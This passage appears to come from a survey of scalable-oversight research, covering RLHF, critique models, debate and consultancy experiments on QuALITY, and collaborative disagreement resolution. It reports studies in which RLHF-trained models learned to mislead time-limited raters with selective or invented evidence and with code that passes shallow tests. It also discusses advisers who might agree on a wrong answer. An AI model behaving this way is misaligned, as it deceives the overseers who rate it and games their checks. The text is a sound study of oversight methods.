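Christiano defended the work by arguing that harder oversight methods are built from the same parts. Debate and recursive reward modeling both need a model that learns from expensive human judgments, and before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought training on such judgments was impractical. The summarization experiments showed that it was practical. They also exposed failures that would have been hard to study on paper, such as the copying that raters rewarded in 2019 and the "pls halp" summaries of 2020.

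Ngo replies that the next step, "to a first approximation", never came. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on scalable oversight, and says neither got far. Taken literally, this is too harsh, because the book experiment was a next step and OpenAI later trained models that write critiques. But he is largely right. The major AI companies adopted human feedback within a few years, while methods for judging what people can't check remained mostly experimental.

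In the replies, Christiano gave what he considered the best argument that his work hadn't had much impact. Most of the follow-up methods didn't work well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected debate and task decomposition to become interesting with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was off by about a factor of 100. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that work better with small models, though they couldn't have known this in 2018.

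### Did it fix only the surface?

Critics also worried that RLHF teaches a model to avoid whatever looks bad, which hides problems that raters can't see. InstructGPT gives them some support, since it learned to do what people asked even when the request was harmful. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. That advantage disappeared without the request, and when asked for toxic text, it produced much more than GPT-3.

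The raters' preferences also had odd effects on the model. The researchers had told raters to reward appropriate uncertainty, and suspected that this was why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer and offered several theories.

Still, some of the improvement was real. On tasks such as summarization, where answers should use only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters could check for this by reading the text. Christiano agreed that some outputs look fine but are bad, and argued that RLHF makes this problem easier to study because researchers can train a model on a weak overseer's judgments, then have a stronger overseer look for what the weak one missed.

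The dispute over RLHF is part of a wider one about what counts as safety research. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capabilities and the computing power used in training. A company can therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. They propose reserving the term "safety research" for work on goals that can be separated empirically from general capability.

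InstructGPT is an awkward case for that test. GPT-3 was 100 times larger than the small InstructGPT but didn't show the same improvement, so human feedback added something that scale alone did not. RLHF also lowered scores on some standard reading and translation tests, and mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training recovered only part of the loss. By those measures RLHF was separable from general capability, yet it was extremely useful commercially. A benchmark correlation can show that a safety score is really measuring capability, but it can't be used to predict whether a safety technique will help sell the model.

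### A less useful testbed

The team probably couldn't have avoided much of this by choosing a task nobody would pay for, because the method that spread isn't specific to summaries. The same 2019 paper also used it to make fiction more cheerful. If the team had worked only on cheerful fiction, an engineer at another company could still have replaced the stories with customer requests.

To contain the method, the researchers would have had to avoid language, keep the results private or use only small models. Each option had a drawback. Experiments without language, such as those in 2018 with pixels and toy puzzles, couldn't show whether people can supervise realistic work. If the results had been private, outside researchers couldn't have found their flaws. Small models wrote poor summaries, and in the book experiment the benefit of reinforcement learning over imitation was clearer in the larger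 model.

The push for larger models may also have mattered more than RLHF. Irving recalled that the team struggled to get language models to follow instructions, then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Christiano thought the stronger criticism of safety researchers was that they helped train large language models, and Ngo understands that Christiano opposed that strategy inside OpenAI. Supporters of human feedback on language had a safety reason for scaling, and they would have had the same reason if they had used a duller writing task.

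Researchers could still have learned a good deal from a narrower project. The most useful lessons about oversight came from raters who took shortcuts, summaries that got worse as their scores rose, and novels that took 12 hours to read. None of these lessons required a general assistant or a hundred million users. Ouyang and colleagues argued that working with real customers gives researchers valuable feedback about which techniques work, and for instruction-following it clearly did. But customers mostly brought requests that a rater could judge in a few minutes, so their feedback was of little help with the problem the team had used books to study.

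## 2022: models that point out flaws to the rater

In the book experiment, raters got a shorter text to read. Several of the same researchers, including Jeff Wu and Jan Leike, then tried helping raters more directly. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to write critiques, comments that each point out a flaw in an output.

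A good critique reduces how much the rater has to check. If Tom dies in a summary but is alive in the last chapter according to a critique, the rater only has to check that chapter. The approach depends on reported flaws being easier to check than to find, which Saunders and colleagues expect to be true for many tasks but not all.

### Six tasks on one passage

The main task was to answer a question by summarizing one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Raters wrote over 6,000 questions, along with summaries that answered them, about more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They chose questions that a keyword search wouldn't answer, and for each passage they usually included one on a topic it didn't cover.

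One of the stories is about a quiet king who never gives orders and does all the work himself. He turns out to be "Minecraft Steve", a character in a video game. The table shows the tasks that the model learned, using this story as the example.

| Task | What the model sees besides the passage | Output in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The question: summarize the story's setting | A medieval kingdom, with the king as the main character |
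| Detect | The question and the answer | Yes, the answer has a flaw |
| Critique | The question and the answer | The answer should mention that the setting is a video game |
| Judge the critique | The question, the answer and the critique | Yes, the critique is helpful |
| Refine with a critique | The question, the answer and the critique | A medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft |
| Refine without a critique | The question and the answer | A better answer, with no hint about what to fix |

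A single model learned all six tasks by imitating raters, with no reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the tasks together so that the critic would have the same abilities as the model whose answers it criticized. For the yes-or-no tasks, they could use the model's probability of "yes" as a score, for example to rank critiques by how helpful they were likely to be.

### Finding flaws with and without help

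In the main experiment, raters listed as many different flaws in a summary as they could. They had no time limit and read only as much of the passage as they needed. Half of them also saw up to eight critiques from the model, ranked by its helpfulness score, and could adopt one with a click and edit it.

Each question came with three summaries. The model wrote one, and a rater wrote the other two, an honest one and a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Six other raters each worked on one summary, three with help and three without.

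Raters who were shown the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in about the same time. Most of the critiques they submitted came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. Much of the increase was in minor flaws and missing information, but they also found additional serious flaws and inaccuracies.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
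| Average rating of those summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The planted flaws are the best evidence because the writers of the misleading summaries recorded the flaws they hid and could check whether anyone found them. A longer list of flaws shows little on its own, since raters who accepted every suggestion would also produce one. Raters found 27% of the planted flaws without help and 45% with it, so they still missed more than half. Saunders and colleagues describe the improvement as 50% more often, although it is an increase of two thirds.

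### Did the raters reach better verdicts?

The experiment didn't measure whether the critiques made ratings more accurate. Ratings of the model's summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9, but there was no correct rating to compare them with, and a harsher rater isn't necessarily more accurate. The share of valid critiques hardly changed, but the lists got longer, so the number of invalid critiques grew too. The figures in the table imply a rise from about 0.23 per summary to 0.39.

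The researchers had first tested whether critiques helped raters choose the better of two answers. A choice counted as correct if it matched the combined judgment of five unassisted raters. Critiques written by people made a single rater significantly more accurate, while the model's critiques brought a small improvement that was within the noise. The researchers dropped this test because it needed far more labeling. The standard was also a bit unfair to the critic, since a rater who learned from a critique about a flaw that all five others had missed would be marked wrong.

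Critiques were also no easier to compare than answers. Raters agreed about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was better, and about as often on which of two answers was better.

Raters could always read the whole source. Most of the passages were under 2,048 tokens, or about four pages. The researchers used longer ones for the assistance experiment, so that assistance could make more of a difference, but even those were at most 3,840 tokens. Raters needed at most about ten minutes, and Saunders and colleagues say that the task isn't hard for people. Unassisted raters missed 73% of the planted flaws, probably because they skimmed or lost focus, and the critiques directed their attention to the right place. This is an effort gap, but a much smaller one than a novel creates. A rater with four pages to read can also judge whether a missing detail matters, which she couldn't do with the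 torn glove.

### What a model can detect but not explain

A critic can only help the rater with flaws it describes. Suppose a model assigns a summary a high probability of being flawed but writes only a vague complaint about clarity. The rater accepts the summary, and the next policy learns to write more like it.

To measure this problem, the researchers compared the model's ability to generate answers, tell good answers from bad ones, and critique answers. They put all three on one scale by having the model write two answers to the same question and keep one.

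- **G (generation)** is the average quality of a single answer, with no selection.
- **D (discrimination)** is the quality of the answer kept when the model picks the one it scores as less likely to have a flaw.
- **C (critique)** is the quality of the answer kept when the model writes a critique of each, a person judges whether the critiques are valid and how severe they are, and the answer with the milder critique wins.

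One measure of quality is how often raters prefer the kept answer to a single unselected one. G is then 50% by definition. Perfect selection would score 75%, because half the time the first answer was already the better one, which counts as a tie with itself, and half the time a better one replaces it. The gaps are simple differences:

$$\text{GD} = D - G \qquad \text{GC} = C - G \qquad \text{CD} = D - C$$

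In a hypothetical case where D is 60% and C is 56%, the GD gap would be 10 points, the GC gap 6 and the CD gap 4. The CD gap would be the improvement available from using the model's own scores but not from using its critiques.

For summaries, the CD gap was positive and stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault. But they also got better at detecting flaws, so the gap did not close.

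If the gap persists as models grow, training on critique-assisted ratings would favor outputs whose flaws the critic can't explain, and raters would overrate those outputs. Had the gap shrunk with scale, developers could have hoped that future models would explain every flaw they detect, so that a rater could take a lack of criticism as a sign that the critic had found no flaws.

This evidence has several weaknesses. The ground truth came from raters like those who had missed most of the planted flaws. The model might also have scored an answer as flawed because it recognized a careless rater's writing style, in which case it had no specific flaw to explain. On artificial tasks with known answers, the gap was positive for logic puzzles but negative for addition and reading comprehension. The negative gaps may arise because something outside the model checks whether each critique is valid,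 which gives critiques an advantage.

One comparison did not rely on raters to find flaws. The model had to choose between an honest summary and a misleading one. It chose the honest one more often when it scored the summaries directly than when it scored its own critiques of them, no matter how many critiques it wrote.

### Critics for code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues applied the idea to computer programs in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning on human ratings of critiques.

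For most of the training data, contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries, then ranked three model-written critiques together with their own description. Knowing about a real bug made them agree more often on which critique was better.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On ChatGPT's own bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, then because they lacked knowledge, for example of a particular software library, and then because the bugs were difficult.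 The short reviews suggest too little effort, but the missing knowledge is a lack of competence, which the 2022 passages had hardly tested.

The researchers also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second raters did so only 6% of the time. That difference probably overstates how much the critiques helped, because only the first group was limited to answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

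The CriticGPT team also found a problem with measuring the gap between the flaws a model can detect and those it can explain. They trained classifiers to predict whether code had been tampered with. In the 10% of cases where the best classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the bug about 54% of the time. A model's yes-or-no score is therefore a poor measure of all the flaws it could point out, and the team left studying the gap to future work.

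As in 2022, the main results were about finding flaws. McAleese and colleagues also tested whether critiques helped people pick the correct solution, and the results were "broadly negative". They gave contractors two solutions to a hard competition problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques from an early critic model didn't help significantly. The team had sampled many solutions to find failing ones that looked convincing, and a single critique of each couldn't expose the bug. A longer exchange, such as a debate between two advisers, might do better. The team also didn't train a model on the assisted ratings to see whether it wrote better code, because that was too expensive.

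### Critics that write for other models

A critique can also go straight to the model that wrote the answer. Saunders and colleagues found that large models could use critiques to improve their own summaries, though rewriting a summary eight times without critiques and keeping the best version may have worked better.

Some later work trains critics specifically to improve answers. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards a critic when its comments lead to a better revised answer, partly to avoid the cost of human labels like those behind CriticGPT. In an example from *Critique-RL* (2025), a critic correctly detected an error in a math solution, but its advice was so poor that the revision was wrong too. A second stage of training, aimed at the quality of the advice, fixed this. Critics trained in these ways may become very good at improving answers without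 becoming better at showing a person what is wrong.

Other approaches keep a person in the process but require less of that person. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), an AI model answered 46% of a set of Chinese mathematics exam questions correctly. People who critiqued its answers were right 53% of the time, and people who critiqued its critiques were right 56% of the time. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 128 answers, in which case the gain from 53% to 56% would amount to four answers.

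### When the flaw is invented

Critic models also report flaws that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues found that the more claims a critique made, the more real bugs it caught and the more fake ones it invented. They could adjust the balance between the two by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing one by its reward-model score plus a bonus for length. They didn't know which balance would help raters most.

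Raters filter out some, but not all, of CriticGPT's invented bugs. Contractors who started from its comments often deleted some, and their finished critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but more than critiques by contractors working alone.

False alarms matter even when nobody believes them, because someone has to check. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's later code reviewer, which can search a whole codebase and run programs. They want it to make the comments with the highest expected value:

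$$P(\text{correct}) \times \text{cost saved} - \text{cost of checking} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

Suppose catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm does harm equal to losing another 20. A comment with a 50% chance of being right is worth 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes. At 30%, it is worth 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out. OpenAI therefore accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. Programmers changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written code and 46% of its comments on code from OpenAI's own model. The team still warns that people may treat a clean review as a guarantee.

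An invented flaw does more harm when the reader can't check it. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) gave AI reviewers the text of scientific papers without the figures, and some confidently criticized the figures anyway. This was rare, and anyone with the paper could check the figure. A rater who hasn't read the novel can't easily check whether a critic has invented a missing chapter.

Two studies from 2025 looked more directly at whether wrong help misleads people, though both used factual claims instead of summaries. In one experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people researched GPT-4's answers online, and half of them also had a guide that GPT-4 had written for checking its own claims. The guide didn't help overall. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

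Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check sentences from Google's Gemini model with different amounts of AI help, focusing on the 280 sentences about which the AI assistant was least confident. When the assistant was right, showing its evidence, reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 86%. When it was wrong, the same information made them significantly less accurate than people without help. Showing only search results and quotations from web pages raised accuracy to 79.3% when the assistant was right and did not measurably lower it when the assistant was wrong.

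A critic of book summaries could likewise show the rater the page where Tom is alive and let her judge the summary. When Saunders and colleagues added quotations to their critiques, raters saved a little under a minute but didn't find more flaws. But the right passage is easy to find in a few pages, and finding it in a novel could take most of the rater's effort.

The benefit may also fade as raters get better. When Jain and colleagues repeated their test with the same pool of people, who had more practice by then, the quotations no longer helped. Showing people the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate overall than they were on their own.

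## 2022 onward: judges kept from reading the text

Saunders and colleagues couldn't tell whether critiques had made ratings of summaries more accurate, because nobody knew the correct ratings. Other researchers, many of them at New York University, used multiple-choice questions about long stories instead of summaries. These questions have known answers, so the researchers could count how often a judge got them right.

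Researchers also controlled the judge's reading time. Advisers, either people or language models, had the whole story and argued for an answer. The judge had a few minutes at most to skim the story, or saw only the quotations the advisers picked out. The researchers could then test whether the arguments helped the judge find an answer she could have found by reading the whole story.

### Questions that skimming doesn't answer

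The questions came from the *QuALITY* dataset (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), which covers 381 texts averaging about 5,000 tokens. Most are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books. Writers read a whole text and then wrote ten questions about it, each with four possible answers.

Two groups tested every question. Five people had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and another five seconds to answer. Three or five others read the text with no time limit. The researchers kept a question if most of the untimed readers agreed on the answer and found the question clear. Kept questions that most of the timed readers got wrong went into a subset called HARD, which contains about half of the 6,737 questions.

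The untimed readers took about 50 to 60 minutes to read a text and answer its 20 questions. In a separate check, the majority vote of three new readers was right on 93.5% of questions, and on 89.1% of the HARD ones. People can therefore answer these questions given enough time, so the gap is one of effort.

Pang and colleagues chose multiple choice partly because ROUGE and similar scores are unreliable for grading free-text answers. But answering a question is also easier to supervise than writing a summary, because everyone knows from the question what matters. If the question about a murder mystery is whose glove was torn, the judge and both advisers know what to look for. These experiments therefore test whether a judge can recognize a false claim, but not whether she can notice an omission that nobody has asked about.

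Many of the answers also depend on only a small part of the text. Untimed readers thought about 19% of the HARD questions needed only a sentence or two of context, and 26% needed a third of the text or more. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for models that read long documents, reports that most QuALITY questions can be answered by extracting paragraphs. Such questions suit advisers who argue with short quotations. Evidence spread across the text, such as signs of slowly building resentment, would be harder to quote.

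### Arguments that didn't help

The first debate experiment on these stories used one argument for each side. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument was at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. Each time a judge in a small test group picked the answer a writer had argued for, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend.

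The main judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. Depending on the round, they had access to the story alone, the story with both writers' quotations, or the story with the quotations and arguments. Clicking on a quotation took them to its place in the text.

About half of the questions had a wrong answer that tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with only the story, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions. Quotations helped, probably because they showed judges where to look, but adding arguments did not help further. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a survey said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them. Judges were also slightly more likely to pick an answer if its argument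 was longer, much like the raters of 2020.

The researchers suspected the problem was that each writer had argued without seeing or answering the other side. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added rebuttals, gave judges five minutes per judgment, and used only the 16 judges who had done best in a pilot with 32.

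Showing judges arguments and rebuttals didn't help either. Judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with them, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. They could also abstain, and the researchers repeated the test with rules that made abstaining more attractive. The arguments had no significant effect under either set of rules.

A rebuttal can point out that something is missing from the story, but it can't prove this with a quotation. One question asks about the main concern of an alien ship carrying a group of humans. Both answers say that it wants to deliver them unharmed, one to its masters and the other to bounty hunters. The writer defending the bounty hunters answer quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the humans arrived damaged, and argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The other side replied that the story never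 mentions bounty hunters. A judge without the story can't search it for the words, and has to reason that the first writer would surely have quoted any mention of bounty hunters.

### Debaters with the story and judges without it

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges never saw the story, only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quoted. The software highlighted these passages so that judges knew they were genuine. The 19 participants, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The researchers used HARD questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context.

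In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotation. The judge could ask questions, and she gave her current probability for each answer. She then either ended the debate or asked for another round. Her score was:

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times she chose to continue. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops scores −1. If she continues twice and ends up 90% sure of the correct answer, she scores about −0.25, but if she is 90% sure of the wrong one, she scores −3.42. The scoring therefore penalizes overconfidence heavily, and the penalty for continuing keeps her from prolonging the debate until she has effectively read the story.

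The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the consultant argued for the correct answer half the time. The consultant could write twice as much as each debater, so the limit on text per round was the same in both. Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies, a difference that is just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The best possible result was probably about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key. Debates were also shorter and revealed an average of only 3.5% of the story.

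Judges' average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. After an average of four rounds with a consultant, they scored worse than they would have by always answering 50%. They were also somewhat overconfident after debates. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

The judges' mistakes help explain why an opponent was useful. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opposing debater would have had a strong reason to quote it. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to make good use of important evidence. Better debaters should make this mistake less often, whereas better consultants should become even harder to question.

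With GPT-4 as the adviser, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% when it argued for the correct one.

The comparisons weren't perfectly controlled. The team began collecting debates in February 2023, developed the consultancy test in June and added GPT-4 in July, and the group of debaters changed over those months. Michael and colleagues ran further checks to support the results, but a ten-point difference based on a few dozen errors is still fairly fragile.

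### Stronger model debaters

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did get a benefit from model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 candidate arguments, and a model without access to the story picked the one that seemed most persuasive. A program compared every quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

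Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 900 words in total. The researchers began with 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. After five weeks of trial rounds, these judges made 953 judgments in the final test. Language models without access to the story also served as judges.

| Advisers | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No adviser |
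|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Human judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. Discarding judgments made with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

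Khan and colleagues also tested what happens as debaters get more persuasive. They ran a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection and revision, and gave each an Elo rating, as in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the predicted chance that the first one wins is:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

A debater with a 100-point rating advantage would win about 64% of the time. The researchers rated each debater separately on defending correct and wrong answers. Debaters had higher ratings when defending correct answers, and the gap was larger for more persuasive debaters. In debates between two copies of the same model, judges were also more accurate when the model was more persuasive. This fits Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for these stories.

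More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. The researchers suggest that chat models have already learned to argue well for correct answers, so selecting for persuasiveness mainly improves their arguments for wrong answers. A consultant has no opponent to expose those false arguments.

Developers can measure how often a debater wins without an answer key, so they could in principle train models to win debates on questions whose answers they don't know. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters against copies of themselves in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). The judge's accuracy improved as the debaters got better.

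They also compared debate with double consultancy, in which two consultants argue for different answers separately and the judge reads both. When each adviser gets only one turn, a debate has the same format, because neither can reply to the other. But models trained for debate still led to more accurate verdicts than models trained as consultants. Training against an opponent can apparently make advisers more useful even if the judge never sees a rebuttal.

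### What had changed since 2022

Verified quotations can't explain why debate failed in 2022 and worked later, because Parrish and colleagues' judges already had quotations, and it was the quotations that helped them. Verification became essential only when judges could no longer read the story. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge couldn't tell.

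Michael and colleagues thought that letting the judge ask questions and keeping the debates open-ended had probably helped. A debater who may face another round has more reason not to lie. But Khan and colleagues' debates had a fixed length, and their judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions, so neither feature seems necessary.

Stronger debaters probably made human judges more accurate. Between the two later studies, judges' accuracy in debates between models rose from 78% to 88%, while their accuracy with model consultants stayed about the same, at 80% and 78%. The studies used different judges and questions, so the debaters may not account for the whole increase.

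The biggest change was in the baseline for debate. In 2022, judges could skim the story and see the best quotations from both sides, and the better judges were right about three quarters of the time before they read any arguments. In 2023, judges knew nothing about the story and started near 50%. The later studies show that two advisers with opposite interests are better than one who may be lying, but they don't show that a debate is better than five minutes with the story and a few good quotations.

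Their main comparisons also didn't include judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, so some of the benefit of debate might come from having two people search the story for evidence. The amount of evidence alone doesn't explain the benefit, because judges did worse with human consultants, who quoted slightly more new text per round than two debaters did together. But the search might still help by giving judges evidence for both answers, since a consultant quotes only what supports one.

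Skimming for five minutes is a much weaker alternative when the text is a novel, so debate might help more there. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their results would extend to questions that need much more evidence.

### A consultant that says what it believes

In Michael and colleagues' version of consultancy, a coin flip decides whether the consultant argues for the right or the wrong answer, which is not how a real assistant behaves. The researchers chose this design as a worst case for a model trained with human feedback, which may learn to sound truthful without being truthful. As a result, a judge who always trusts the consultant picks the correct answer only half the time.

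This makes consultancy easier to beat. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, so the judges were right in the other 60%. If half of the consultants were dishonest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges were right about 88% of the time with honest ones. Suppose the consultant had instead been honest nine times out of ten, and the judges had behaved in the same way. Their accuracy would have been:

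$$0.9 \times 88\% + 0.1 \times 60\% \approx 85\%$$

That is slightly better than debate's 84%. A judge who knew how reliable the consultant was could do better still, since she would be right 90% of the time if she always agreed with it.

The alternative is open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Recchia and colleagues trace the term to a 2024 proposal by Fabien Roger. They say that they, like Kenton and colleagues (2024) before them, found open consultancy hard to reliably beat. In their own test, people who first read arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong, but not overall.

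Assigned consultancy tests whether a judge can resist a persuasive liar, while open consultancy tests whether an elaborate procedure gets more correct answers than simply asking the model. A judge who always agrees with the consultant can do very well on the second test, but she is a poor supervisor because she never catches a mistake. Still, a debate method that gets fewer correct answers than she does will be hard to justify for everyday use.

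Roger's version also trains the adviser on how convinced the evaluator is. He argues that without this step it isn't a strong baseline, because a model that has never been trained to persuade may not be good at it.

### More convincing but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did something very similar in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, though not as a baseline for debate. They trained a small version of Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, to choose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argue for its choice. They first trained it to imitate arguments from Michael and colleagues' experiments, then used reinforcement learning to increase its score from a reward model.

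They tried two reward models. One was trained on the verdicts of Khan and colleagues' judges, who had no time limit but couldn't read the stories. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two chatbots the same question and choose the better reply. Both rewarded correct answers only to the extent that people preferred them.

To test the result, the researchers hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. These raters had the full story but only three minutes to decide whether the model's answer was correct. They stated their confidence on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning, and no rater saw the same question twice.

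The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that raters approved. The researchers measured it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase can't simply mean that the trained model failed on trickier questions.

| Reward model learned from | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of story questions | False approvals | 41.0% | 65.1% |
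| Judgments of story questions | All rater errors | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | False approvals | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | All rater errors | 40.8% | 48.2% |

The model's answers were hardly more accurate than before. With the reward model based on story questions, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

According to the raters' feedback, the trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments. Khan and colleagues' quotation checker would have caught any invented quotations, but not real ones chosen to mislead. In 2019, raters had preferred sentences they could quickly find in the text, which led to models that copied from it and were usually accurate. Here, the arguments that won approval were often false.

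Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in programming. In a pilot, computer science and engineering students checked programs by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests each, so the researchers rewarded a model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. The students then had ten minutes to judge each program. After the model was trained, their false approval rate rose by 18.3 points. Its programs were harder to read and passed the students' own tests while failing on other inputs.

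Only the people who tested the finished models had time limits. For the story questions, the people who provided the training judgments had no strict deadline. The experiment therefore shows that training on ordinary approval can make a model better at fooling people in a hurry, but it doesn't show what would happen if the training judgments also came from people in a hurry. It also used small models and didn't test whether an opponent would have helped raters notice the false claims.

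### Letting the advisers agree

Debate gives both advisers a reason to look for errors, but it requires one of them to keep defending a wrong answer after hearing a good objection. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the advisers change their minds.

Their experiments used questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, collections of very difficult exam questions, mostly at graduate level. The judges were language models that could read the whole question but usually didn't know enough to answer it, so this was closer to a competence gap than to the effort gap in QuALITY.

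Two stronger models answered each question separately. The researchers kept 620 cases in which the models disagreed and exactly one of them was right. Over up to five turns, the models tried to identify the "crux", the premise or step behind their disagreement. After each exchange, a model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge then read the discussion and gave a verdict.

Overall, judges were right 62.1% of the time after these discussions and 49.2% after debates. Since one of the two proposed answers was always correct, a judge who tossed a coin between them would have been right 50% of the time. The results depended a lot on the advisers:

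| Advisers | Discussion | Debate | Double consultancy | Always believing the stronger adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.5% | 52.2% | 59.3% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 67.6% | 46.3% | 54.6% | 64.9% |

The researchers conclude that their method is most useful to weak judges. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, it beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge but lost to debate by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger ones. They left out GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking because the judges in those tests hardly differed in ability, so the conclusion rests on a single pair of advisers. With that pair, showing the judge two independent sets of arguments worked better on average.

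The judge also had very little to do, since the advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. Accuracy therefore depended mainly on which adviser gave way. When the advisers were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who always sided with Claude would have been more accurate than the discussion was, although a real judge might not know which adviser to trust.

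Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they acknowledge that a dishonest model would be a problem for both their method and debate. But if both advisers would rather agree on a wrong answer, the rules of debate still require one of them to argue against it. In a discussion they can agree, and a judge who accepts nearly every agreement will approve the answer.

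## 2022 onward: AI-generated labels in place of human raters

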